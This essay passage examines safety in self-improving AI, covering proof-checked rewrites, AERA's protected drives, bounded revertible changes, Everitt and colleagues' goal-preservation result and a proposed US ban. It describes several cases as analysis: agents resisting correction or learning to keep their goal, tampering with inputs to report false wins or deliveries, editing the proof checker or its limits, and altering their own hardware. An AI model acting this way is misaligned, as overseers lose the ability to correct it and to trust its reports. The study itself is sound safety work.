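Proving things about software has since come to take much less work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A separate program checks every step of a proof, so users do not have to trust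 the model that wrote it.

This weakens Nivel and Thórisson's objection where it concerns cost and the pace of change. If a model can redo a proof whenever the software changes, engineers no longer have to wait decades for a standard. But the new proofs cover much less than a Gödel machine would have to prove. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that the library is useful, or that a different one would be worse.

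Showing that a rewrite is safe in some specified way is easier than showing that it is beneficial. To prove that a new planner never commands a speed above two metres per second, a verifier needs the planner's code, a precise statement of the limit and some assumptions about the computer. Proving that the planner will deliver more parcels also requires a correct model of the building and everyone in it, which faster proof-writing does not supply.

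A system could therefore combine proof with testing. It would accept a rewrite only with a proof that the new code respects certain limits, and then test whether the code is any better. The system could not be allowed to edit the proof checker or the list of limits, because it could then remove a limit, such as one on speed, and prove that its new code respects those that remain.

How much verification would help depends on where a system's behaviour comes from. In AERA, engineers could verify the executive once and prove, for instance, that no learned model can write to the drives. In a coding agent, they could verify the harness, but most of the agent's decisions come from the language model, so a proof about the harness could only establish limits on what those decisions can affect.

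### Small changes that a system can undo

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* proposes to make each change so small and provisional that it needs no advance proof. In a 2017 talk, also called *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink said that changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

The system stores its knowledge in small units called granules, of which AERA's models are an example. Like a new AERA model, a new granule such as "the lift is free just after nine" starts with very low confidence. The system uses it to make predictions and checks them, but does not use it to choose actions until enough of those predictions have come true.

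In AERA, a model needs at least four correct predictions to reach a reliability score of 0.8. If the robot acted only on models that scored at least 0.8, a worthless model that was right half the time by luck would have a one in 16 chance of qualifying after its first four predictions. Out of 1,000 such models, roughly 60 would qualify. Most would soon fall below 0.8 as further evidence came in, but until then the robot would act on some bad predictions.

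The method is weakest against rare and serious errors. A granule that is right 9,999 times and then causes a disaster will have an excellent rating until the disaster. The system can delete the granule afterward, but it can't undo what the robot has done. Like AERA's developers, the three researchers assume that the world is not too deceptive, especially while the system is young and has a teacher to protect it.

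A good rating also shows only that a granule is accurate, not that acting on it is safe. For example, a robot might correctly learn that people move aside when it drives straight at them. The paper therefore requires separately that a change not damage useful knowledge and that it not lead to actions that break the constraints people have set. The rating process addresses the first requirement. For the second, the paper relies on regular tests by the people responsible for the system.

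These tests would give the system tasks that it can complete only by coming close to breaking a constraint. The robot might have to deliver an urgent parcel through a crowded corridor, at first in a setting where failure does little harm. Depending on the result, the testers could put the robot into service, teach it more, scrap it or correct the constraints. They would also examine how it fails. A robot that slows down as the corridor fills up is easier to trust than one that works perfectly until it hits someone. A robot that fails suddenly can still earn some trust if it first reports that its confidence is falling.

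The paper describes this testing method as work in progress and reports no experiments with it. The method would also be slow. Kumar (2016) explains in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* that people would have to teach the machine in person, much as they teach a child. The tests also have to succeed early, because the paper proposes that people build their trust before the system becomes too powerful or able to deceive them. After that point, testers may see only good behaviour.

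Coding agents follow some of these principles. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its old versions and tests each new one, so its changes are revertible and rated. But the changes are much larger than granules, and each new version goes into use as a whole. The rating also depends on a fixed benchmark. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. This also limits oversight, because a test that can no longer distinguish better versions from worse ones will not detect a harmful change either. Developers therefore have a reason to keep changing the test, but people who rely on it for control need to know who changes it and how.

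### AERA's protected motivations

AERA's designers limit what the system can revise from experience. In their 2013 report on the architecture, they require that it never rewrite how it manages its motivations, because doing so might let it break the constraints they imposed.

The same report describes AERA as a system that no outside operator can control directly. It evaluates instructions against its existing knowledge, as a person would. Designers fix the system's ultimate goals, or drives, but an operator who later tells a robot running AERA to wait by the lift only gives it new information. The robot will wait if its models connect obedience with one of its drives, for example because its owner rewards it for following instructions. If it is very busy and no useful model applies to the instruction, the executive may never process it.

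An emergency stop should not depend on the system's reasoning. A switch that cuts power to a robot's motors works regardless of what the robot has learned, as long as the robot cannot or will not prevent someone from pressing it.

The design in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* gives people more control after the system starts. They can revise its goals and constraints while it runs, but the system cannot modify the routines that turn goals into subgoals. It also has a permanent drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, so that it cannot avoid discovering a violation by choosing not to look. According to the paper, careful programming still cannot rule out every way around a drive; for example, a robot with suitable tools might operate on its own hardware.

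A system may not always act on a drive, even if the drive is protected from rewriting. AERA's designers wanted it to postpone or drop some of its main objectives when resources ran short. Drives can also represent constraints, and AERA settles conflicts between goals by comparing their expected values. Suppose the robot has a constraint against blocking the fire exit, with an expected value of 0.5 at that moment, and a delivery worth 0.6 that would block it. By the published rule, the robot goes ahead with the delivery. The programmers would have to ensure that important constraints always had the higher value.

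A drive also needs concepts to connect it with the world, and AERA learns most of these. For example, programmers might give a robot a drive to keep people safe, along with a hand-written model that counts a collision with a person as a failure. If the robot learns to recognise people in an office where everybody is standing or sitting, it might classify someone lying on the floor as a bag and try to push them aside. Anyone who inspected the drive would still find it exactly as the programmers wrote it.

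The protection is fairly narrow. It prevents the robot from replacing "keep people safe" with an easier goal, such as "keep moving", so the robot's plans will still aim at whatever it considers to be people's safety. The protection does not cover whether the robot identifies people correctly, what it believes will harm them, or which subgoals it adopts to protect them. NARS has a related problem, in that derived goals can persist after they no longer serve their purpose.

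If the concepts were frozen as well, a detector for people would fail in situations its programmers had not imagined. In the 2017 talk, Steunebrink argued that a system can respect an ethical constraint only if it understands how a chain of actions leads to a violation, and that it has to learn this. A practical compromise is to keep a few simple safeguards in fixed code, such as stopping the motors when a bumper touches something, and to retest the important concepts whenever the system has learned a lot.

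### When an agent keeps its own goal

AERA's drives stay the same because the system cannot rewrite them. Another agent might be able to rewrite its drives but choose not to. For the ideal agents that Everitt and colleagues analysed, that choice depends on how they value the future.

In their model, a utility function gives each moment a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up its future scores, with a discount factor γ that makes later ones count for less. If it expects the same score u at every step, the total is:

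u + γu + γ²u + … = u / (1 − γ)

Suppose the chess-playing agent finds a way to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. Assume that γ is 0.9, that honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a total of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and that the agent would average only 0.1 per step if it stopped trying to win. The three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would value honest play and self-modification as follows.

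| Agent | How it values the future | Honest play | Changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming it will go on acting as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, predicting how its changed self will act | 5 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse a change to its goal. To preserve its goal, an agent must therefore judge the future by its present goal and foresee how a modification would change its behaviour.

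The result does not depend on any penalty for self-modification, so a realistic agent remains free to make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. *Model-based Utility Functions* had already shown that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain would not change its utility function or how it discounts the future. Everitt and colleagues' proof does not require a strict gain. It also allows the agent to make any modification at any time, so the result covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

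Besides resisting correction, a realistic agent may resist learning. If its designers intended its goal to improve as it learned what people want, the agent would prefer to keep its current goal. It may even stop exploring. If the delivery robot could set its own temperature, the number that controls how often it tries a route that looks worse, it might choose a value close to zero because it currently believes every such trip is a waste.

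The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with its own inputs. A chess agent that refuses to change its utility function might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. A delivery robot could similarly scan parcels as delivered and leave them in the lift.

A stable goal therefore helps oversight only if it is the right goal or includes accepting correction. The argument in Steunebrink's talk is that people can control a much more powerful system only if it controls itself, so its values must settle before it can stop anyone from switching it off. This has the same problem, because if the wrong values settle, their stability will keep them in place.

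### Self-improvement in law

Legislators have begun to consider restrictions on AI that improves itself. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

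Such a ban would affect different systems depending on how it defined recursive self-improvement. In ordinary political use, the term means AI that builds better AI. A law could instead refer to systems that change the rules or code they run on, or to systems that change the way they improve. The table applies each definition to the designs described above.

| System | Changes the rules or code it runs on | Changes how it improves | Builds better AI |
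|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Yes, by adding rules | No | No |
| CLARION | Yes, by extracting rules | Yes, through its learning settings | No |
| LIDA | Yes, by learning schemes | Only through what it attends to | No |
| NARS | Yes, by composing procedures | No | No |
| Ikon Flux | Yes | Yes, by design | Not demonstrated |
| AERA | Yes, by learning models | Some settings, by design | Not demonstrated |
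| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Language model that helps to train its successor | No | No | Yes |

A ban on systems that change their own rules would cover all six architectures, including Soar, which has done this since the 1980s. A ban on systems that change how they improve would cover CLARION, which can reset its own learning rate. It would not cover the language model in the last row, which never modifies itself but comes closest to what most people mean by AI that builds better AI.

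The choice of system boundary would matter in law as well as in theory. If a law banned any program that modifies itself, a company could move the part that makes the changes into a separate program, as AIDE² does with its outer agent, and argue that neither program modifies itself. A rule about what a developer does with all its programs together would be harder to avoid, but it would have to specify how much help from an AI model counts as the model building its successor, since engineers now use coding agents for much of their ordinary work.
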